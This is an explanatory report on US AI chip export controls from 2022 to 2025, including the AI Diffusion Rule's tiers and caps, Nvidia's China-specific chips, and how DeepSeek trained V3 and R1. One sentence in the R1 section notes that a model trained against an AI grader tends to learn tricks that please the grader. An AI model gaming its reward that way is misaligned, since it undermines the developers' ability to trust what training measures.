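# The AI Diffusion Rule, DeepSeek and the fight over US chip export controls, 2025–2026

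## US chip export controls before January 2025

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, twice responded to a new limit by designing a chip that stayed within it. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. A week later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model good enough to make people question whether the controls worked at all. Over the next two years the government dropped the Diffusion Rule, banned exports of a chip called the H20 and then allowed them again, and opened the way for exports of the much stronger H200, while Congress argued over how to track chips after export.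 Most of these disputes concerned limits and definitions that BIS had written between 2022 and 2024.

### Why chips became a point of control

AI developers need chips for both training and inference. Training builds a model by having thousands of chips adjust its internal numbers for weeks or months. The chips exchange partial results throughout, so slow links between them can hold up the whole job. Inference runs the finished model to answer users or to reason at length. A single answer takes little computing, but a popular service produces a great many. For inference, how fast a chip moves data to and from its memory often matters more than how fast it calculates.

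AI chips are much better suited to AI work than ordinary processors because they carry out huge numbers of calculations at once, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia designs its chips in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. According to ABC News, only a few companies can make such chips, and each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and scarce kind that also comes from only a few suppliers.

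That concentration makes control possible. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contrasts chips, which are physical and have a narrow supply chain, with algorithms and know-how, which spread through publications and conversation. The main reason for caution, also in the report, is that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 1,000 chips today needs about 350 a year later, so a country short of chips can still reach today's level after a delay. Egan replies that advancing the frontier still takes exponentially more computing, so the shortage continues to hurt anyone who wants to lead.

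The legal power to control chip exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that the act puts BIS in charge of "dual-use" goods, meaning commercial products that also have military uses. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and it can restrict American goods that are not on the list if the buyer or the intended use is a concern. It can also restrict some goods made abroad with American technology, which matters a great deal for chips made in Taiwan. Exporters apply for a licence, and BIS decides under a stated policy. If that policy is a "presumption of denial", BIS normally refuses.

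### October 2022: a limit on two things at once

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and the part covering chips took effect on 21 October. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and if its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was 4,800 or more. A chip doing 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 600 trillion 8-bit operations, reaches 4,800 exactly. Most licence applications faced a presumption of denial. The rule also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence.

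The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid them by making a chip that met just one. Nvidia had good reason to try. When it described its exposure in China in August 2022, it disclosed $400 million in expected quarterly sales (Fortune, 2023). Its leading chip at the time, the A100, moved data to other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, while the A800, the version for China, moved it at 400 (Silicon UK, *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*). The 2022 rule also covered any chip "programmable to have" the forbidden link speed, which explains why Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test (Euronews, 2022).

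Nvidia then did the same with its next generation, announcing the H800, a version of the H100 for China, on 21 March 2023 (the date given by JW Insights). The cloud businesses of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it, according to South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. The slower links between chips hampered training on large clusters, though engineers could partly work around them. The chip's arithmetic speed stayed well above the 4,800 threshold.

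H800 sales to China ended sooner than the industry expected. BIS announced new limits on 17 October 2023, to take effect on 17 November. But Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports that on 23 October the government told Nvidia the limits applied immediately to its strongest data-centre chips, including the H800. Chinese companies could therefore buy the H800 legally for about seven months, from March 2023 to 23 October 2023, though the start date is approximate because some customers had the chip before the March announcement. The cut-off stopped new shipments but did not affect chips already in China, so DeepSeek could lawfully train on H800s a year later.

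### October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

BIS had concluded that chips outside the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. Its remedy, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to drop the test of link speed altogether. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this was the very measure around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. Two other measures took over:

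TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

TPP stands for total processing performance. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, for a basic step of AI arithmetic, multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The industry counts that step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The speed on a chip's data sheet already includes this doubling, so TPP is that speed multiplied by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The speed must be the one for "dense" calculations. Advertisements often give a figure twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip zeros.

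A limit on performance density closes a loophole in a limit on speed alone. A buyer refused one large chip could order several small ones, each under the limit on speed, and wire them together. Modern small chips have a lot of computing power per square millimetre, so a density limit covers them.

The rule combined the two measures in four tests and controlled any data-centre chip that met at least one of them. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,820. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a die of the same size. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or about 2,370, and its density is about 2.9.

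| TPP | Performance density | H100 (15,820; 19.4) | H20 (2,370; 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | meets the test | TPP too low |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | meets the test | density too low |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | above the range | TPP too low, by about 30 points |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | above the range | density too low |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold, while the H20 only narrowly avoids the limits. If the H20's TPP had been slightly higher, at 2,400, it would have needed a density below 1.6 to avoid the controls, and so a die of more than 1,500 square millimetres, nearly twice its actual size. With the same TPP on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, it would have reached a density of 3.2 and met the last test for control. Its density is low because the calculation counts the logic die's whole area,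 and the H20's large die delivers only about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic. Given these numbers, Nvidia almost certainly designed the H20 to fit the rule. None of the numbers measures memory, and the H20's fast memory later became the main argument for banning it.

BIS normally refused licences to export chips in the first two rows of the table to China. Torres Trade Law's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports of AI Chips* shows that both thresholds were still in place in January 2025. Exporters could ship chips in the last two rows to China after notifying BIS, which then had 25 days to object. The controls did not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres. The H20, a data-centre chip, needed neither a licence nor a notification.

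The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. In its filing of 17 October, Nvidia (2023) named Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam among the new destinations. The chips it listed as affected included the A100, A800, H100 and H800, as well as the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. BIS presumed approval for most of the added countries, so the requirement was meant more to track chips than to block them. BIS also asked cloud companies how it might regulate customers who rent computing power remotely, but left the question open.

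The controls affected Nvidia immediately. China had supplied as much as a quarter of its data-centre revenue, but by February 2024 that share had fallen to a "mid-single-digit percentage", the company's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in remarks reported by Fortune (2024). She also said the US government had not licensed Nvidia to ship restricted chips to China. The H20 offered Nvidia a way back into that market, and the government did not object in principle. In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China, provided they withheld the best ones, as quoted in Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

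### December 2024: memory and machines

The third round, on 2 December 2024, kept the TPP and density thresholds unchanged and targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips. Chinese designers cannot build a competitive AI chip without high-bandwidth memory, and BIS began to require licences for such memory when sold separately. The new requirement did not cover memory already packaged inside a finished processor, so the H20 stayed legal. BIS also placed controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List, its register of foreign buyers who face special licence requirements.

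### What the controls were for

Officials gave several reasons for these controls, and the reasons did not all serve one goal. In the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited mostly military concerns. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, and jam and intercept signals, and that it was also using AI to track its own citizens. In its announcement, quoted by the law firm Thompson Hine (2022), BIS said it wanted to make it harder for China to buy advanced chips with military uses or produce them at home.

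On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the October rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set a broader goal in a speech. He said the United States should no longer aim to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of rivals and instead needed "as large a lead as possible". The law firm Covington (2022) treats the speech as the preview of the rules. When a public comment on the rule cited the speech, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that its controls were consistent with the policy Sullivan had described. By October 2023, BIS had also named a more specific concern, the training of frontier (most capable) AI models that might help with weapons design or cyberattacks.

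BIS wrote that it had not imposed the controls as "protective trade measures" and that it wanted trade in civilian goods to continue. Raimondo's remark about selling chips fits that position but is in tension with Sullivan's remark, since every H20 sold to a Chinese company adds to the computing power of the country that the United States means to outpace.

Commenters had raised some of the later objections to the controls before DeepSeek was widely known. One told BIS that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China, and that China could probably develop better ones, slowly and at great cost. BIS agreed that this was true of some weapons but said that the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers used to design them, do need advanced chips. Another commenter wrote that the controls had already helped Chinese suppliers. BIS acknowledged that the controls might open a gap for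 Chinese firms to fill and promised to watch for it, but did not say how much the controls would have to delay China to justify that risk.

The same event can therefore matter more for one aim of the controls than for another. A strong Chinese model trained on legally bought chips is a setback for anyone who wanted the largest possible US lead. It reveals much less about whether Chinese weapons laboratories are short of computing power, and there is little public evidence on that either way.

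## January 2025: how the AI Diffusion Rule worked

Up to the end of 2024, US controls on AI chips applied to China, to several dozen other countries and to Chinese companies wherever they operated. A data-centre company in Brazil or Poland could import any number of H100s without a licence. The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export the strongest chips to any country, capped what most countries could buy, and extended export controls to the most capable AI models themselves. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence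 Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### Why BIS wanted a worldwide rule

BIS began its case for the rule with the risk that people would misuse advanced AI models. It cited the US intelligence agencies' February 2024 threat assessment, which warned that such models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. One example in the rule is a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives a novice working protocols for a weapon, and troubleshooting when they fail. These were forecasts, but the White House wrote in its announcement that countries of concern were already using AI, some of it American, in such ways. It gave no examples.

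A finished model can be sent abroad in seconds, but training one takes a large cluster of chips, which are easier to count. BIS therefore set out to control where anyone could build clusters large enough for frontier training. Its earlier rules were based on the judgment that even a few advanced chips could help the Chinese military. The new rule dealt with large numbers of chips in countries with which the United States had no particular dispute, but where Chinese companies' subsidiaries might still buy them. BIS also thought that every model trained or stored abroad, even in an allied country, added to the risk of theft.

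BIS also saw reasons to allow chip exports. American developers might need foreign sites for their largest clusters, and foreign companies might find uses for AI that American ones would miss. The White House wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Selling only to close allies would have defeated that aim, and unrestricted sales would have left large clusters abroad uncontrolled, so the rule rationed chips by destination, buyer and quantity.

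### Three groups of countries

The worldwide licence requirement applied to the top category of chips under the October 2023 thresholds, which included the H100 but not the H20. Gaming graphics cards of any speed could still be shipped without a licence to any country outside the group that included China. BIS also claimed authority over more foreign-made chips, so an H100 shipped to Brazil would have needed an American licence whether it came from Taiwan or California.

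The outcome of an application depended largely on which of three groups the destination belonged to. Law firms such as Perkins Coie called these groups tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose these 18 because their governments had measures to prevent diversion (the transfer of chips to forbidden users) and because their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

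The bottom tier included China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. The middle tier contained all the remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. These included NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, as well as India, Israel, Singapore and Saudi Arabia.

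The rule changed little for China. BIS kept its presumption of denial for the strongest chips. It asked exporters using the notification procedure for certain weaker chips to provide more information, including each chip's memory bandwidth. Reviewers were to check whether that bandwidth exceeded 1,000 gigabytes a second. The H20 needed no notification, so exporters did not have to report its bandwidth.

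How BIS would treat a buyer depended on its location and on where it and its ultimate parent company were headquartered. A German company in Germany could import H100s without a licence, under a standing exception. The exception did not cover an Indian company's data centre in Germany or a German company's data centre in India. Both would have needed a licence, though Perkins Coie read the rule as presuming approval in both cases. A Chinese company's data centre in Germany would have faced a presumption of denial.

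Exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad had required licences since 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that, for the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its own worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied, and BIS confirmed that it did.

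Chip sales to the 18 allies faced almost no restrictions, though the White House wrote that "no restrictions" applied. Each allied buyer had to sign a one-off certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the top tier, or rent them to such companies for training the largest AI models. Once a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller also had to send the certificate to BIS. The license exception for these sales was still in the federal code in August 2026, under the title *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR.

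### The cap on each middle-tier country

The rule gave every middle-tier country a default allocation of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Divided by the H100's TPP, that comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,820 ≈ 50,000 H100s

The limit was set in computing power, so a country that bought faster chips would have reached it with fewer of them. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is about 2.3 times as fast at arithmetic as the H100, so the same allocation would have covered only about 22,000 B200s. The allocation also didn't depend on a country's size, so India's was the same as Malta's.

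BIS would presume approval until a country reached its limit and refuse applications after that. It would count only chips licensed from 2025 onwards and subtract any that broke, went missing or were resold abroad. Applicants would have to attach a purchase order, and a licence would generally last one year instead of the usual four, which made it harder to reserve part of the allocation for later. BIS promised to publish a running total for each country.

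A government could as much as double its country's allocation, to about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The White House said these agreements would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with American efforts. The rule included a list for countries that had given such assurances, but it was empty when the rule was published.

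Small purchases needed no licence and did not count against the cap. The limit was 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,820 ≈ 1,700 H100s

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this limit to everything a buyer received under the exception in a year, from all sellers, although the White House described it as a limit on the size of an order. BIS counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. A separate exception let private companies import chips outside the cap to build into servers, if the finished machines went to permitted customers. The White House expected the "overwhelming majority" of orders to fall under the small-order exception, and BIS estimated that the whole rule would add only 800 submissions to its workload.

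BIS expected models trained with 10^26 operations to be markedly more dangerous than earlier ones. If H100s run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, 1,700 of them need nearly five years to perform that many operations, so BIS had little reason to worry about that number of chips. The 50,000 allowed under the country cap need only about two months, so one buyer could still train such a model if it obtained the entire allocation and put it in one place. BIS was relying on the most advanced models to require far more computing power over time, since leading developers planned clusters many times larger by the end of the decade.

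The rule also did not limit the number of small buyers. A hundred unrelated companies could together have imported 170,000 H100s a year, more than three times their country's cap. Those chips would have been little use for frontier training unless someone gathered them in one place, and the exception did not allow buyers to pass them on.

### Validated end users

Companies that wanted far more chips could apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for vetting. Under a programme BIS had created for data centres in October 2024, a company that passed became a validated end user and could import chips without a licence for each shipment. The Diffusion Rule split this status into universal and national versions. Chips for either kind of company did not count towards the country cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

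Universal status was open to companies with headquarters in the top tier, such as the large American cloud companies. One approval let them build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. In return, they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

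A US company that owned chips equal to a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have placed up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 (7 per cent) in any one of them. The White House predicted that the 7 per cent share would amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips". A company would have needed nearly three million chips to place that many in a single country, though one with a million could have reached that number across several. Because the limits were percentages, an American company could keep building abroad as long as it built enough at home. It also had to give BIS 180 days' notice before any chips went to a new data centre.

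Companies from any country outside the bottom tier could apply for national status, but each approval covered operations in only one country. The rule capped the company's total stock of chips in that country, and the cap rose over time.

| Period | Ceiling per company in each country (million TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| April–June 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
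| July–September 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| October–December 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Every ceiling is an exact multiple of 15,825, so BIS evidently picked round numbers of H100s and converted them. It set the ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced training to need. Several approved companies could operate in one country, each with its own ceiling. Three of them could together have held 960,000 H100s by 2027, nearly 20 times the country's default cap of 50,000. In practice, the default cap limited only companies that BIS had not vetted.

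The rule is less clear about whether a company could get national status without its government's help. In one passage, BIS wrote that assurances between the two governments "may be sought" before it approved a company. But its list of conditions required an arrangement between the governments, and BIS added that it might withdraw the status if either side ended the arrangement.

The security conditions barred a validated company from having ties, including joint research projects, to the foreign military and intelligence bodies that BIS restricts. The company also had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. This second condition also mattered commercially, since a Gulf company that wanted H100s in bulk would have had to do without Huawei's AI chips.

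Its data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The rules required windowless server rooms and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Former employees of the Chinese government or military could not have unescorted access, and people who had worked for Chinese companies needed extra vetting. The standards for data centres, staff and AI cybersecurity were to apply only from 15 January 2026.

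Each company had to report to BIS twice a year how many chips it had at each site. Applicants for national status also had to name their customers and explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel to nearby secure servers, a form of the location verification that Congress later debated.

Even with this status, a company needed BIS's permission to train the largest closed models outside the top tier, or to rent chips to companies from outside it for such training. It could still run finished models for customers and rent out chips for inference. Preparations continued for a time under President Trump. On 29 January 2025, nine days after he took office, the Census Bureau announced in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES* (2025) codes that exporters could use to report shipments to both kinds of company.

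### The control on model weights

Training a model produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Having a copy also makes it easier to remove safeguards, such as those that stop the model from helping to design a weapon. The rule therefore required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer does not publish them) if its training had used more than 10^26 operations.

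BIS would presume denial of licences to export model weights to companies headquartered outside the top tier. An American developer could store its weights in an allied country without a licence. It could also store them in a middle-tier country if the company receiving them had a top-tier parent and the data centre met the security standards. It could not give them to an Indian company, although that company could still use the model over the internet. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips under US jurisdiction. BIS thought that training on this scale was impossible without advanced chips, so few foreign models of this size would have fallen outside the control.

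The 10^26 threshold was a stand-in for a model's ability, which tends to rise with the amount of computing used in training. BIS chose that level because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, and it said it would consider better measures as they appeared. But at the rate of algorithmic progress that Egan reports, after 16 months a developer could match a model at the threshold with a quarter of the computing and export the new model without a licence.

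Published weights needed no licence, however much computing had gone into them. BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged that, for now, the benefits of published weights to researchers, small companies and people studying AI's risks outweighed the danger. Developers could also train a published model further without bringing it under the control, provided the additional training stayed within a limit that was never lower than 2 × 10^25 operations.

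BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best open model, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model's weights when they could download a stronger model. Each better open model from any country would therefore have narrowed the control, and Chinese companies were already publishing strong ones.

### A company that wants 100,000 H100s

A Brazilian data-centre company that wanted to own 100,000 H100s in Brazil would have needed 1,582.5 million TPP, at the 15,825 TPP per chip that BIS evidently used. That was twice Brazil's default allocation. Under the small-order exception, which allowed 1,700 chips a year, the company would have needed 59 years to buy them all.

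With an ordinary licence, the company could have bought about 50,000 chips, provided no other Brazilian buyer had used any of the country's allocation. If Brazil's government had reached an agreement with Washington that doubled the allocation to 1,580 million TPP, the company could have bought 99,842 chips, plus the remaining 158 under the small-order exception. But this would have used up Brazil's allocation until the end of 2027, leaving other Brazilian companies to place small orders or obtain validated status themselves.

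National validated status suited this company much better. Its ceiling would have reached exactly 100,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027, and none of those chips would have counted against Brazil's allocation. In return, the company would have had to meet the full set of security conditions and give BIS a list of its customers. On the stricter reading of the rule, the two governments would also have needed an agreement. The company would still have needed permission to train a closed model in Brazil using more than 10^26 operations.

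If the Brazilian company had been willing to build abroad, it could have applied to build in Spain, where Perkins Coie read the rule as giving it a presumption of approval. It could also have rented chips from an American cloud company. Under the 7 per cent limit, a cloud company with universal status could have put 100,000 H100s in Brazil if it owned the equivalent of at least 1.43 million worldwide. The Brazilian company could then have used them for inference and for training smaller models without applying to BIS. Renting from an American provider also fitted the White House's aim of keeping the world's AI on American technology.

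## January 2025: what DeepSeek built, and with which chips

On 20 January 2025, a week after BIS released the Diffusion Rule, DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On several tests of mathematics and programming, R1 did about as well as o1, which the American company OpenAI had announced the previous September. DeepSeek built R1 from its earlier model V3, which it had said cost $5.6 million to train. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* compares this with estimates of tens of millions of dollars for rival models.

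DeepSeek began inside High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. High-Flyer spun it off in May 2023 and funded it alone because outside investors showed little interest, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, a report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. The report puts DeepSeek's staff at about 150.

### V3's $5.6 million training bill

DeepSeek wrote in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that V3 has 671 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, which Chinese companies could legally buy until October 2023. It measured the work in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and assumed an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

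| Stage of V3's training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns it into a useful assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training therefore took about 54 days on the 2,048 chips. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the $5.6 million is a hypothetical rental cost. At the same rate, renting 2,048 H800s for a full year would cost about $36 million.

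DeepSeek said the total left out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting data. The 5,000 hours of post-training look especially low because V3 learned partly from the output of an early R1-type model, and DeepSeek does not appear to have counted that model's training. Patel and colleagues compare quoting the $5.6 million to giving the price of one part as the price of a whole product. They note that one of V3's main techniques took a team several months to develop, and they estimate that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history.

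Other companies' accounts support that reading. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared three AI companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used less than half of each company's research computing. The $5.6 million is best understood as the cost of repeating V3's final run for someone who already had the design, data and code.

V3 may also have benefited from work that OpenAI had paid for. Patel and colleagues think that some of V3's training data came from OpenAI's models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but say that DeepSeek did not deliberately add such answers in the last phase of pre-training.

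### Checking the GPU-hours

A common rule of thumb gives the computing that a training run needs:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

To process one token, a model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition. During training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per active parameter, for a total of about six. Multiplying six by V3's active parameters and by its training tokens gives about a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights.

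Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each H800 must have averaged about 343 trillion operations a second. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, which peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. V3's training therefore ran at about 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak, or 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak. Epoch AI calculated 23 per cent of the 8-bit peak by assuming that DeepSeek had a slower version of the H800, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, describes the faster one. The paper also gives the work per token as 250 billion operations, against 222 billion under the rule of thumb, which ignores some of the work of comparing tokens with one another. The higher figure raises the rate to about 20 per cent of the 8-bit peak.

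None of these rates is hard to reach, so DeepSeek did not need hidden chips to finish the run in the time it reported. Some people doubted that so little computing could produce so good a model. Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much and did much worse on tests, which Epoch AI attributes to design improvements made after Llama 3. The check is limited because only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it used, although anyone can count the parameters in the published weights. The calculation also cannot distinguish between the H100 and the H800, which are equally fast at arithmetic.

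### Saving computation and memory

Much of V3's efficiency comes from a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. Most of V3's layers instead contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one more that is always active. For each token, the model scores the 256 experts and uses the eight that score highest. Zhao and colleagues compare V3's 250 billion operations per token with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with fewer total parameters.

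The design wastes chips if the model keeps choosing the same few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit mostly idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a heavy penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly relied on a gentler correction. After each training step, it slightly lowered the selection score of every overloaded expert and raised that of every underused one, without changing how much a chosen expert's output counted.

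A second technique, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when the model runs. To write each new token, a language model consults stored data about all the earlier ones, and reading that store is a large part of why memory bandwidth limits inference. With its 128 attention heads (parallel ways of looking back at the text), V3 would ordinarily have to store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek trained it to compress them into 576. Over 61 layers, at two bytes a number, that makes:

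576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

Llama 3.1 405B needs about 516,000 bytes of memory per token. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek's V3 would store about 9 gigabytes and the Llama model about 66.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is in theory twice as fast as using 16-bit numbers. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so scaling a large block of numbers to fit one extreme value rounds many small values to zero. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that an extreme value affected only its own group. It also found that the H800 kept too few digits when adding up long lists of 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test, so it moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.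 DeepSeek was the first to publish a model of this size trained this way, but Patel and colleagues say that leading American laboratories had used 8-bit training for some time.

### Working around the slower links

These savings would have helped on any chip, but DeepSeek also had a problem specific to the H800. Nvidia had cut the speed of its links to other chips in the same server from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 to satisfy the 2022 rule. A mixture of experts depends heavily on such links. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the data for each token had to travel to the chips that held its eight experts and back. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating.

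DeepSeek's main remedy was to calculate and move data at the same time. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, divides the work into small batches and feeds them through the model from both ends, so that a chip can calculate on one batch while the data for another is in transit. To make this work, the engineers reserved 20 of each H800's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent, for moving data instead of arithmetic.

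DeepSeek also reduced the traffic between servers, where links were slower still, at 50 gigabytes a second. It limited each token to four of the eight servers. The data crossed to each server once, then travelled over the faster internal links to the right chips. DeepSeek fitted each server with eight network cards to make up for the internal links' limited speed. During training, it also avoided splitting single layers across chips, a common method that needs very fast links.

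The controls therefore used up some of DeepSeek's engineering time and some of each chip's capacity, but they did not stop the run. They may have had more effect on its size. Zhao and colleagues designed a network for up to 16,384 chips but connected just over 2,000, because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

### How reinforcement learning produced R1

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. DeepSeek first applied this to V3's base version, the model before post-training, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. This produced a trial model called R1-Zero.

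Guo and colleagues describe the procedure. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave a reward if the final answer was correct, or if code passed its tests, and another if the answer followed the required format. DeepSeek used fixed rules because a model is liable to learn tricks that please an AI grader. It then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

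Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 each, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training shifts the model towards the correct ones. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Comparing answers within a group also takes less computing than the usual method, which trains a second model, often about as large, to estimate the reward to expect.

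R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of either. Its answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read.

To make R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples. It then applied reinforcement learning, this time with a small reward for keeping to one language. It used the partly trained model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained the base model on both sets. A final round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning.

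| Test | V3 | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), per cent | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), rating | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
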